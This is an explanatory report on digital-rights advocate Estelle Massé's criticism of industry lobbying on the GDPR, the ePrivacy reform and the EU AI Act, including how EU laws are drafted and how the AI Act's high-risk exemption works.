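# Estelle Massé's criticism of industry lobbying on EU data protection and AI law

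## Who Estelle Massé is and how the EU makes digital laws

Estelle Massé is a specialist in European data protection policy who worked for Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, before joining the European Commission. At Access Now she argued that companies which profit from personal data had more access to EU lawmakers than the public did, and used it to loosen the rules. She made this point most plainly in a post she signed for Access Now on 24 January 2017, two weeks after the Commission proposed new rules on private communications: "Private industry has a disproportionate presence and power in crafting legislation".

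That is a claim about both access and cause. Meetings, letters and seats at hearings can show who had access. Establishing whether that access changed a law is harder, and depends on who could alter a draft, when they could do so, and how much of this outsiders could see.

### From Access Now to the Commission

Access Now began in 2009, after that year's disputed Iranian presidential election, and has its headquarters in New York. It campaigns on internet shutdowns, surveillance and data protection. In Brussels it belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of privacy and civil rights groups. Massé had been an intern at EDRi, according to *Estelle Masse*, a 2017 speaker page from the re:publica conference. Access Now also lobbies lawmakers, by sending them amendments and testifying before them, so its staff describe corporate lobbying as opponents rather than neutral observers.

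Access Now described Massé as a policy analyst in December 2015. Her last title there, according to Access Now's *Estelle Massé (Archived Bio)*, was Europe Legislative Manager and Global Data Protection Lead. She also sat on the Multistakeholder Expert Group that helps the Commission apply the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data. This gave her a regular channel to the Commission, although the group dealt with applying an existing law rather than drafting a new one.

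Conference pages now list an Estelle Massé as a policy officer in the Commission's justice department, in the unit for international affairs and data flows. She is the same Estelle Massé who worked at Access Now. CPDP's *Estelle Masse*, a page of the annual Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in Brussels, names Access Now as her previous employer. CPDP's *Estelle Massé* lists a master's degree in European law from the University of Granada, which also appears in her Access Now biography.

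The exact date of the move is not public, but it falls within a span of less than a year. The last item on the Access Now biography page is a press release of 4 July 2023, and the Council of Europe's *CPDP 2024* (2024) lists Massé under the justice department for a panel on 22 May 2024. An online speaker profile, *Estelle Massé*, shows the Commission title above sessions from 2022 onwards, but it uses one title for all years and so cannot date the change. Massé therefore made the criticism between 2015 and 2023, as an advocate outside the institutions, and it does not express a Commission view. It also predates the Digital Omnibus, the November 2025 package in which the Commission proposed to amend several laws that Massé had worked on.

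### What the three laws protect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. It binds companies, public bodies and other organisations that collect or use such data, including firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. They need a legal ground for collecting or using the data, and the best-known ground is consent. *Protection des données et respect de la vie privée en ligne* (2022), a guide for citizens on the EU's Your Europe site, sets out people's rights to see, correct, transfer and delete their data. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It replaced rules from 1995, when only 1% of the EU population was online, according to Access Now.

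The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, nicknamed the "cookie law", protects the confidentiality of communications and limits tracking. It binds telecoms operators and any website, app or advertiser that stores or reads information on a user's device. It overlaps heavily with the GDPR, but the two laws serve different rights. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *Europe's Cookie Law Is Really a Law About Surveillance*, explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats private life, the home and communications separately from personal data. For example, a letter between two companies can be confidential even if it contains nothing personal. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites journalists who obtained billions of commercially traded location records from Germany and Belgium. The records, which ordinary apps had gathered for advertising, exposed movements around hospitals, ministries and NATO buildings.

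A directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own national law, while a regulation applies directly in all of them. In January 2017 the Commission proposed to replace the ePrivacy Directive with an ePrivacy Regulation that would also have covered newer services such as WhatsApp. The EU never adopted it, and most of Massé's criticism of lobbying concerns this reform.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. Its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It mainly binds providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, and places lighter duties on the organisations that use them. Riskier uses carry stricter duties. Software that screens job applicants, for instance, counts as a high-risk system. The GDPR also applies when an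 AI system handles personal data.

### How a draft becomes law, and where lobbyists can act

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose these laws. One of its departments writes the draft, usually after a public consultation. Companies and campaign groups can respond to the consultation, ask officials for meetings and supply studies. Lobbying is easier at this stage than later, because removing a sentence once it is in the draft takes a majority. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, reported that industry used one-to-one meetings, joint letters, commissioned research and exclusive events to lobby the Commission, and later the Parliament, on ePrivacy.

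Before publication, the other Commission departments review the draft and can ask for changes. A company that fails to persuade the lead department can try another with different priorities. Massé's post of January 2017 is largely about this review. A draft of the ePrivacy Regulation had leaked in December 2016. Departments from Home Affairs to Research then reviewed it, and the version of 10 January 2017 was, in Massé's reading, much weaker for users. Outsiders see little of this process. They could compare the two versions only because of the leak, and they could not tell from the texts which department had asked for a change or whom it had met beforehand. The leak also helped industry, since the privacy-friendly draft spurred on the corporate campaign, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

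The proposal then goes at the same time to the Parliament, which represents citizens, and the Council, which consists of the member states' governments. Each amends the text and adopts its own version, a step that usually takes between six months and three years, according to Access Now's May 2019 post *The EU ePrivacy saga*.

In the Parliament, a committee does most of the work on a proposed law. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's report, and "shadow" rapporteurs follow the proposal for the other political groups. Any member can propose amendments, including wording that a company or campaign group has drafted. Access Now (2017) analysed 827 amendments to the ePrivacy proposal and listed the best and the worst. Because amendments and votes are public, researchers can compare them with lobbyists' papers, which makes the Parliament the easiest place to look for signs of influence.

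It is also comparatively open to opponents of industry. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2017) records that Access Now testified on the proposal before the Parliament's civil liberties committee in April 2017. The Parliament took ten months to agree on its version, and Access Now judged that it had strengthened the proposal despite heavy pressure from technology and telecoms companies. In the International Association of Privacy Professionals' article *Inside the ePrivacy Regulation's furious lobbying war*, Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green member who had steered the GDPR through the Parliament, called the industry's lobbying on ePrivacy unprecedented.

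In the Council, national officials negotiate in a working party, the member states' ambassadors prepare the decision, and ministers take it. A progress report on ePrivacy went through all three stages in under three weeks, scheduled for the working party on 21 May, the ambassadors on 24 May and the ministers on 7 June (Council of the EU, 2019). Since each government forms its position at home, a company can lobby a ministry in any capital without visiting Brussels. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom used the Netherlands' freedom of information act to obtain the lobbying papers that the Dutch government had received on the GDPR, and *The Lobby-tomy* (Kreiken, 2016) analyses them.

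National lobbying may favour companies more than lobbying in Brussels does. Joe McNamee said in an IAPP interview, *Joe McNamee moves on from EDRi*, that civil society is weak in many member states, so large technology companies can push harder there. McNamee had spent years opposing these companies in such disputes, but his explanation is plausible, because an organisation with a small office in Brussels can follow one Parliament far more easily than the governments of what were then 28 member states.

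Campaigners also had access to the Council. According to Access Now, in May 2018 it gave a presentation on ePrivacy to the Council's telecoms working party with EDRi and Privacy International, and proposed its own amendments. Some businesses supported the reform too. In December 2018, Access Now joined 37 consumer organisations, NGOs and internet companies in urging governments to move it forward. None of this refutes Massé's complaint, which was that industry had disproportionate access. But a list of industry meetings proves little unless it is compared with a list of the other side's meetings.

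Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, they meet the Commission in a trilogue, which Access Now (2015) described as the final stage, where the three institutions agree on a common text. A few negotiators work in private, usually from a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's version, the Council's version and the emerging compromise. Lobbyists can still suggest wording for the last column if they know what is being negotiated. Campaigners do this too, and in July 2021 Access Now, EDRi and three other groups published a four-column document on ePrivacy. After the trilogue, the Parliament and the Council vote on the agreed text, which they seldom reopen at that point.

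The GDPR passed through all of these steps. According to Bloomberg BNA, it was proposed in 2012, the Parliament's version followed in 2014 and the Council's in June 2015, and agreement came on 15 December 2015. The ePrivacy Regulation stalled in the Council, whose members took four years to reach a common position, in February 2021, and the trilogue never produced a law. Such delays matter to any account of lobbying because the 2002 directive stayed in force, so a company that preferred it to a stricter regulation could keep the old rules without winning any amendments.

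The Commission can also propose to amend a law already in force, as it is doing now with the Digital Omnibus. The justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Domínguez de Olazábal, by contrast, thinks the ePrivacy rules are getting weaker.

### Which words are Massé's

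Access Now published its criticism in several forms, and readers can easily credit Massé with sentences that other people wrote. The strongest evidence of her own views is text she signed alone. On lobbying, the main example is the ePrivacy post of January 2017. *The EU ePrivacy saga* is slightly weaker evidence. Access Now lists it on Massé's biography page under 22 May 2019, but that page also includes press releases and joint letters, so the listing does not establish that she was the sole author.

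Press releases need more care, because they mix the organisation's text with quotations from named staff. When the Commission published its ePrivacy proposal on 10 January 2017, Access Now's release stated that new loopholes reflected "intense lobbying" by industry. Massé, quoted in the same release, was milder. She called the proposal a "rather bittersweet start" and did not mention lobbying, but she made the accusation under her own name two weeks later. In November 2019, when the member states' representatives rejected a draft of the regulation, Access Now's *EU states vote on ePrivacy reform* quoted Massé as saying "EU states turned it into a surveillance toolkit". In that sentence she blamed governments and did not mention companies.

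There is less on record from Massé about lobbying during the GDPR negotiations. Access Now's December 2015 release quotes her welcoming the agreed text as "privacy-enhancing legislation", though the organisation added that some loopholes were concerning. Raegan MacDonald, then Access Now's European Policy Manager, made the best-known accusation from those years in the organisation's *European privacy reform is broken badly*, saying that the reform had met "an unprecedented level of lobbying from companies and foreign governments". Massé's longer work on the GDPR came after its adoption. Access Now lists a January 2018 guide for lawmakers that draws lessons from the law, and annual reports on its enforcement followed.

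Most of the texts on the AI Act are collective. Massé co-wrote *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, which Access Now published on 17 February 2021, two months before the Commission's proposal. Access Now issued its press release on the proposal, and its submission to the Commission's consultation that August, as an organisation. Massé also spoke on a panel about the AI Act at a privacy congress in 2022, according to IAPP's *Estelle Massé*, but the items that Access Now lists under her name from June to October of that year are about other subjects, mainly GDPR enforcement and data transfers. The list ends in July 2023, five months before negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act, so it includes no assessment by Massé of the final text.

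## How Massé says lobbying weakened the GDPR and the ePrivacy reform

Massé criticised both the GDPR and the ePrivacy reform, but she blamed industry under her own name only over ePrivacy. She pointed to weaknesses in the GDPR's text, and Access Now, as an organisation, connected them with lobbying.

### Loopholes in the GDPR

On 17 December 2015, when the Parliament's civil liberties committee approved the final GDPR, Massé said that "some loopholes made their way into the text". She thought the compromise lacked ambition and failed to make needed changes to the 1995 rules, but she did not say who was responsible. Her remarks appear in Access Now's press release *European Parliament approves new rules for data protection in the EU*, which also lists the law's weak points: companies' freedom to collect data for their "legitimate interests", untested mechanisms for sending data abroad, and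 exceptions for national and public security. This list and the release's reference to "unprecedented levels of lobbying" are in Access Now's words, not hers. Companies had reason to lobby on legitimate interests and transfers, but the security exceptions mainly serve governments.

Raegan MacDonald was also accusing governments when using a similar phrase in March 2015. Access Now published it after a leak of Council documents, which it read as showing that member states, led by Germany, were cutting back consent and the right to object. MacDonald said those states were "gutting the proposal".

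The fullest account of the GDPR lobbying is in Access Now's *Creating a Data Protection Framework*, a January 2018 guide for lawmakers worldwide. It lists Massé as the contact, not the author, so its arguments are the organisation's. Access Now wrote that industry had tried to weaken existing standards and block stronger ones, and that some lawmakers had copied lobbyists' amendments. Access Now had also obtained an email showing that the Commission's Home Affairs department worked alongside the US administration early in the reform.

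Legitimate interest was among the most disputed provisions. It lets an organisation use personal data without consent unless the person's rights outweigh its reasons for doing so. Companies wanted a broad, loosely defined version, while campaigners wanted to delete it or limit it tightly. According to Access Now, lawmakers spent the last months of negotiation adding a duty to weigh the company's interest against fundamental rights, which satisfied neither side. Access Now mainly objected that companies do the weighing themselves, possibly without the people concerned knowing.

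Part of that objection is overstated. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR generally require an organisation to tell people that it relies on a legitimate interest, and which one, and Article 21 lets them object. But the company that wants the data does make the first assessment. The 1995 directive already had a similar balancing test, so the GDPR largely kept an old rule. That fits Massé's 2015 complaint, which was more about missed improvements than lost protections.

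Access Now found the same reliance on companies' own judgement in the rules on data breaches. An organisation that loses data decides whether the risk is high enough to tell the people affected, although it has an economic interest in playing the risk down. In the guide, Access Now also criticised an exception that allows the use of sensitive data, such as health records, for research and statistics without consent.

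However, companies did not get the voluntary codes they had sought for years in place of binding law. Access Now knew of no voluntary scheme that had worked for users. The GDPR made the rules binding and raised the maximum fine to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to Access Now, fines had previously reached at most €150,000. The law kept codes of conduct and certification as additions to the binding rules, and Access Now accepted them in that role.

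### From a call for repeal to the 2017 proposal

Industry groups then argued that the new GDPR had made the ePrivacy Directive unnecessary. According to Access Now, 12 associations of telecoms companies, online services, publishers, advertisers and hardware makers called for its repeal in 2016. Access Now noted that the associations' members might not all share this position. Access Now advised the Commission to replace the directive with a regulation, cover messaging services and strengthen the protection of metadata, which is data about a communication such as its time, duration and participants.

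The Commission did not repeal the directive, and its proposal of January 2017 extended the rules to messaging services. But the text had changed since the leak of December 2016. Massé, in her post for Access Now, compared the two versions on these points:

| Subject | Leaked draft, December 2016 | Published proposal, 10 January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy by default | Makers of software and hardware must consider privacy from the start of development and set products to the strictest privacy settings | Only software makers have duties, and they offer users a choice of settings |
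| Metadata | The description includes data that identify a device or show where it is | The description leaves out both, according to Massé |
| Representation | Consumer organisations and NGOs can represent users in court or before a regulator | Two short provisions on remedies, with no such right for NGOs |

Massé's criticism is somewhat harsher than the proposal's text supports. She wrote that the proposal "merely invited" companies to offer privacy settings, but Article 10 obliged software makers to offer an option that blocks third parties such as advertisers, and to make users choose a setting during installation. The proposal did lose the protective default, which matters because many people never change their settings. On metadata, Massé compared the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), but Article 4 of the published proposal still counted a device's location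 as metadata when it came from providing the communications service.

The change on representation may have mattered most in practice. Few people would go to court alone over a tracking cookie, but an NGO can bring one case for many users.

Massé attributed the changes to lobbying, writing that Brussels is "where lobbying dreams often come true". Her post does not link any of the changes to a particular company, letter or meeting. She infers the influence from the timing and from who benefited, but the departments that reviewed the draft may have had their own reasons for the changes. Industry also got much less than the repeal it had asked for.

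### The lobbying moves to the Council

*The EU ePrivacy saga*, a May 2019 history that Access Now lists under Massé's name, gives her account of the next two years. After the Parliament strengthened the proposal in 2017, lobbyists turned to the national governments in the Council, where different industries used different arguments.

According to this history, publishers and advertisers led the campaign because they relied on tracking to earn money. A few of their representatives claimed that the regulation would restrict press freedom. Massé wrote that advertisers and some publishers had persuaded governments to remove important rules on privacy by design and by default from the Council's draft. This is her most specific claim that lobbying changed a text, since she identifies the industries, the institution and the rules.

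Large technology companies and telecoms operators wanted more freedom to use communications data, in some cases without users' knowledge or consent. They argued that strict rules would hinder innovation and the fight against crime, including child sexual abuse. Massé called these claims largely unsubstantiated, but noted that the Council had begun to write this freedom into its draft.

Massé thought the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook users' data to target voters, strengthened the case for strict rules on tracking. The Council still restored none of the protections it had removed.

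### Governments' own interest in the text

In the same history, Massé gave an explanation besides lobbying, which was that governments wanted to keep data retention possible. Data retention laws make telecoms companies store records of their customers' communications for the police to consult later. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled out retaining everyone's data, and many governments considered the rulings too restrictive.

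Access Now used a freedom of information request to obtain a Council document on data retention. In it, governments admitted that they did not know how to carry out the targeted retention the court would accept, and wanted an ePrivacy law that "leaves the door open" to future retention laws. Massé reported that the Council's draft excluded national security activities and allowed retention without the court's safeguards.

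Other reporting supports this explanation. In *Confidentiality of electronic communications*, a news report on the Council's progress in 2019, Petitjean wrote that many member states wanted to use the regulation to settle data retention after the court's judgment. Wahl reported in *Council Agrees on Negotiating Mandate for E-Privacy Regulation* that the Council's final position of 2021 included data retention. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Massé's claim about publishers because it includes the governments' own statement of what they wanted.

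Massé concluded in her history that the main obstacle in 2019 was a lack of political will among some member states. She wrote that the Council could agree on even a complex law within six months if it wanted to. This is compatible with her criticism of lobbying, since companies may have helped to weaken governments' political will, but it makes governments responsible for the delay.

In November 2019, when Massé spoke of a "surveillance toolkit", the member states rejected a compromise draft from Finland, which then chaired the Council's meetings. Agence Europe's *Member States do not agree on ePrivacy Regulation* reports 14 votes against, including those of France and Italy, and nine in favour. Massé also called the vote a missed opportunity, and Access Now argued that governments should have adopted a position despite the text's flaws, so that negotiations with the Parliament could begin.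 The vote count does not show whether the opposing governments found the text too strict or too weak.

The Council agreed on its position on the ePrivacy text on 10 February 2021, with Germany and Austria abstaining, according to Euractiv's *Mixed emotions as Council finally adopts position on ePrivacy text* (2021). Access Now called the deal "underwhelming" in the title of a press release that it lists on Massé's biography page.

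The Council's text was a partial success for companies. It let them reuse communications data for a new purpose compatible with the original one, but did not add legitimate interest as a ground for processing, according to *EU's ePrivacy reforms inch forward*, by the law firm Freshfields. The Parliament wanted to ban cookie walls, which shut out visitors who refuse tracking. The Council would have allowed them where users had a genuine alternative, such as a paid version, according to Morrison Foerster's *ePrivacy Regulation* (2021).

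### The industry's case and Massé's replies

Companies gave three main reasons for opposing strict ePrivacy rules: overlap with the GDPR, unequal treatment of competitors, and lost advertising income.

The overlap argument was that the GDPR already protected users and offered several legal grounds for using data, while the ePrivacy rules relied too heavily on consent. CIPL, a think tank with corporate members, made this argument in its *Recommendations on Transparency, Consent and Legitimate Interest under the GDPR* (2017) and asked the EU to add legitimate interest to the ePrivacy regulation. In CIPL's view, the balancing test makes the organisation responsible for protecting people, and the organisation is best placed to judge the risks. Access Now objected to legitimate interest in the GDPR because it left this judgement to the organisation.

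The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE also sought closer alignment with the GDPR. In *The Council shows a more balanced ePrivacy Regulation is possible* (2021), it argued that further use of data was crucial for connected health and smart manufacturing. A company that handles data under both laws can find it harder to know what is legal when they set different grounds for similar uses.

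Access Now replied that the laws protect different rights and should complement each other. This is a good answer to the demand for repeal, because the GDPR does not protect all confidential communications. It answers complaints about duplication less well, because Access Now had advised the Commission in 2016 to avoid duplicating the GDPR and to reuse its definitions, breach rules and enforcement system.

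Townsend Feehan, who led the online advertising association IAB Europe, told IAPP in a 2017 interview that the GDPR made secret tracking illegal and impossible, and that campaigners were therefore warning about something that did not exist. Location records that journalists later obtained from data traders suggest that secret tracking did exist, since many users could not have known about that trade.

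Telecoms operators objected that online competitors such as Facebook could use data in ways that operators could not. According to Total Telecom's *EU set to reform e-privacy laws after compromise*, they lobbied to be allowed the same commercial use of metadata. Extending the rules to messaging services would have reduced the inequality by restricting the competitors, but the operators wanted more freedom for themselves. The mobile operators' association GSMA (2021) welcomed the Council's provision on compatible reuse as a step in the right direction and asked for more.

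Publishers and advertisers feared for their income. Feehan said the Parliament's text would stop website owners from setting the terms on which people could enter their sites, which she called a denial of property rights. In 2021 the magazine publishers' association EMMA and its newspaper counterpart said that the coming negotiations threatened the financing of independent journalism. They also feared that privacy settings in browsers would make companies such as Google the gatekeepers of users' consent.

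Massé accepted that advertising was an important source of income for online media, but she argued that publishers had other sources, that advertising was becoming less important, and that its role in funding media did not give advertisers "carte blanche" to invade readers' privacy. This is a reasonable argument about rights, but it includes no estimate of how much a newspaper would lose if many readers refused tracking. The history also leaves out the publishers' concern about browsers, which had some merit because a browser maker with an advertising business could gain from controlling settings its competitors depend on.

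Massé's answer on child sexual abuse was too narrow. She wrote that nothing in the proposal would limit obligations under criminal law, but some messaging companies scan for abuse images voluntarily. This scanning lost its secure legal basis in December 2020, when the EU's confidentiality rules began to cover messaging services. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive to allow it. Talks on extending the exception failed in early 2026, and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* predicted a legal vacuum from 3 April. The companies had therefore identified a real legal problem, even if some also used it to seek much wider permission to use communications data.

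The results differed by industry. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the Council's 2021 position, while the publishers complained that governments had dropped essential safeguards for online media at the last minute. The French search engine Qwant, which competed with Google by promising privacy, even lobbied for strict rules, according to IAPP.

### Withdrawal and the Digital Omnibus

In its 2025 work programme, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the ePrivacy proposal within six months unless agreement was in sight, according to *ePrivacy Regulation* by the former Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer. EDRi's *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025) blames pressure from advertising technology and telecoms companies, together with governments that cited national security. This is close to Massé's account of 2019, but EDRi is an ally of Access Now, so it does not provide independent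 confirmation.

The withdrawal did not give industry everything it wanted either. The old directive remained in force, including its consent rule for most tracking, which the 12 associations had tried to abolish in 2016. DIGITALEUROPE did not get the new regulation it had asked for, with the Council's more flexible rules. But companies avoided the stricter rules the Parliament had voted for.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to both laws in the data part of the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or operate AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the member states kept this idea in the position they adopted on 21 October 2026. Many AI companies already relied on legitimate interest for training, but its legality was disputed. The new rule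 would settle the dispute in their favour by making legitimate interest, which Access Now had listed among the GDPR's loopholes in 2015, an explicit basis for training AI.

The Council rejected part of the Commission's plan and kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. This preserved the range of information that the law protects. Websites would have to wait four months after a visitor refuses cookies before asking again, but they would not need consent to measure contextual advertising, which is based on the page rather than the visitor's profile. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, adds that they would not need consent to limit how often someone sees an advertisement either.

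Browser settings were again a point of conflict. The Commission had proposed that browsers be able to send a user's cookie choice to websites automatically, which could have removed most cookie banners. In June, Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that the Council wanted to delete this article after intensive lobbying, and its October position contains no such duty for browsers. The episode resembles Massé's account of the privacy-by-default rules in 2018, but this time others are making the criticism.

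None of these changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules is law yet. Stroebele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in early October. The Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick.

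## Letting companies judge their own risk: the criticism of the AI Act

In February 2021, Massé and two colleagues objected that the Commission's plans for AI would let companies judge their own case. Access Now had raised a similar objection to legitimate interest in the GDPR. No draft existed yet, so Massé and her colleagues criticised the method the Commission had chosen.

### Rights or risks

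In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission had suggested sorting AI systems by risk and focusing regulation on the high-risk ones. A system would normally be high-risk only if both its sector, such as health, and its particular use involved significant risks. A few uses, such as hiring, might count as high-risk in any sector.

Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) rejected this approach in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. Fanny Hidvegi was Access Now's Europe policy manager and Daniel Leufer its Europe policy analyst. The article does not show who wrote which part, so this report attributes its argument to all three.

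They started from the idea that a person's rights apply in every case, however small the danger. Under a risk-based law, how much protection people get depends on an estimate of the danger. The three accepted such estimates when a company assesses its own operational risks, but objected to a company weighing those risks against other people's rights, partly because companies "have an interest in downplaying the risks" to get products to market.

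A dangerous system wrongly classed as low-risk would then escape proper oversight. Their example was software that guesses people's gender from their faces. It systematically misgenders trans and gender non-conforming people, though many people consider it trivial.

Hidvegi and colleagues wanted to put the burden of proof on whoever develops or uses an AI system. Every system, public or private, would need a human rights impact assessment by independent experts and regulators before use and regularly afterwards. A risk assessment could follow, to decide how to respond to the findings. They also wanted an outright ban on uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. Access Now and 61 other organisations were already calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as live facial recognition in public places.

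They took the GDPR as their model and disagreed with the many in industry who described it as a risk-based law. In their view, the law gives people rights and companies duties, and refers to risk only in specific situations such as data breaches. They cited the EU's data protection authorities, who said during the GDPR negotiations that people's rights apply whatever the level of risk.

The GDPR's rule on legitimate interest makes it a less clear-cut model than this suggests. The claim that rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests" is also too strong as a description of EU law. The Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate limits on most rights, and courts regularly balance privacy against the freedom to run a business. The objection to companies doing the balancing is more convincing, because it holds even if rights can be limited, as long as companies have a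 reason to understate the danger.

Their alternative would also have been expensive, because independent assessors would have had to examine spam filters and spelling checkers as well as hiring software. The article does not estimate how many assessors this would take.

The article, which carries Massé's name, criticises companies' incentives under the future AI Act but does not claim that companies had shaped it. It attributes the risk-based approach mainly to the Commission's wish to protect innovation and increase the use of AI, not to lobbying.

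### Access Now's response to the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 kept the risk-based approach but dropped the two-part test. An annex listed high-risk uses, including evaluating job applicants and checking people's creditworthiness. Every system intended for a listed use was high-risk, so companies could not avoid the duties for high-risk systems by judging their own product harmless. Most providers would still assess their own compliance, since the draft required outside assessment mainly for biometric systems.

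Access Now said the proposal fell short of the minimum needed to protect human rights. In a press release issued the same day, *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems*, it welcomed the first bans and a public database of high-risk systems, but objected that the bans were vague and that the draft had no procedure for adding new ones.

In the release, Massé compared the moment to the GDPR's adoption and said the lesson of the GDPR was that "the enforcement chapter of this future regulation will matter a lot". Access Now was concerned that new AI authorities would overlap with the data protection authorities and weaken them. Neither Massé nor Access Now mentioned lobbying in the release.

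Access Now then worked within the approach it had opposed. Its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the proposal a "workable framework" that needed serious changes. In May 2022 the organisation led the drafting of an amendment that would have let the EU update every risk category as technology changed, according to Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal*.

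Some of the bans the three had asked for became law. The final Act prohibits biometric systems that infer characteristics such as race or sexual orientation, but not software that guesses gender. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. It also requires some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, banks and insurers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights. They do this themselves, without the independent experts that Hidvegi and colleagues wanted.

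### How the high-risk exemption entered the law

The main dispute over self-assessment came later, when the Council and the Parliament changed the rule on listed uses. Massé is not known to have commented publicly on this change or on the rules for general-purpose AI. The criticism of both came from Access Now, Massé's colleagues there, and the organisation's allies.

The Council's December 2022 version excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In the Parliament's June 2023 version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that saw no such risk had to notify a national authority, which had three months to respond.

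In September 2023, late in the trilogue, more than 115 organisations asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's wording. Access Now, EDRi and the European consumer organisation BEUC published the appeal. According to Access Now's *Joint statement*, "Big Tech and other industry players" had lobbied for a loophole letting companies decide whether the law applied to them. The signatories predicted that countries would interpret "high-risk" differently, that authorities would lack the staff to check companies' assessments, and that careless developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones. EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023) added that companies had "profit incentives to understate the risks".

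The statement names no company, meeting or lobbying paper, so its claim about the cause is unsupported. It also says companies could decide "unilaterally", which overstates the Parliament's version because that included a three-month check. Its argument about incentives is sound, however, and closely follows the one Massé and her colleagues made in 2021.

Industry argued that the original list caught harmless systems along with dangerous ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, welcomed the final deal's exemption for this reason. Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that, in the CCIA's view, developers could now "demonstrate that a system does not pose a high risk". The joint statement called for a return to the old rule without addressing this point or proposing another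 way to exempt harmless tools from the duties.

The negotiators kept an exemption but made it more specific. Under the final rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
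- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will do a job.

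The provider makes the first decision. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the reasons to a national authority on request. The four conditions leave less room for interpretation than the Parliament's "significant risk", but the Act dropped the Parliament's advance check. An authority can still investigate later, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

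### Two recruitment tools

Two products used in recruitment, which is on the high-risk list, show where the exemption applies. One reads applications and ranks the candidates by how well they seem to fit the job. The other copies details from each applicant's CV into a standard form.

The ranking tool cannot use the exemption, because it evaluates people using their personal data, which is profiling. The ban on exempting profiling overrides the four conditions, even if the provider argues that the ranking is only preparatory and a recruiter makes the final choice. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also rule out a general exception for human involvement, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains.

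The reformatting tool probably qualifies. According to Freshfields, the draft guidelines list converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. As long as the tool only moves a name, a degree and past employers into the right fields, it does not evaluate anyone. Its provider would then document this, register the tool and avoid the main high-risk duties.

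The result changes if the provider adds a score for "relevant experience", because the tool then evaluates applicants. It may also change if the same reformatting function is part of the ranking product. The draft guidelines exempt a component only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The profiling rule therefore removes much of the danger that the 2023 statement described, at least in employment. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the rule keeps a substantial share of human resources tools out of the exemption. But the provider still decides first whether its tool profiles people, and an authority with few staff may never check. The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, on 19 May.

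### General-purpose AI

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use, which did not suit a model that can write poems, summarise contracts and assess job applicants. It had no rules specifically for such models. In December 2022 the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, according to motoring.co.za's *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023).

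Companies that built these models wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft and Google had argued for this before OpenAI did. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) recounts that in September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper arguing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". GPT-3 was then OpenAI's best-known language model.

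This division makes sense because a model's developer often cannot know that a customer will use the model to screen job applicants, while the customer can test it on real applications. But the customer cannot see how the developer trained the model and may be unable to correct a bias in it. If only the customer has duties, the developer has none, even though it is best able to fix the bias.

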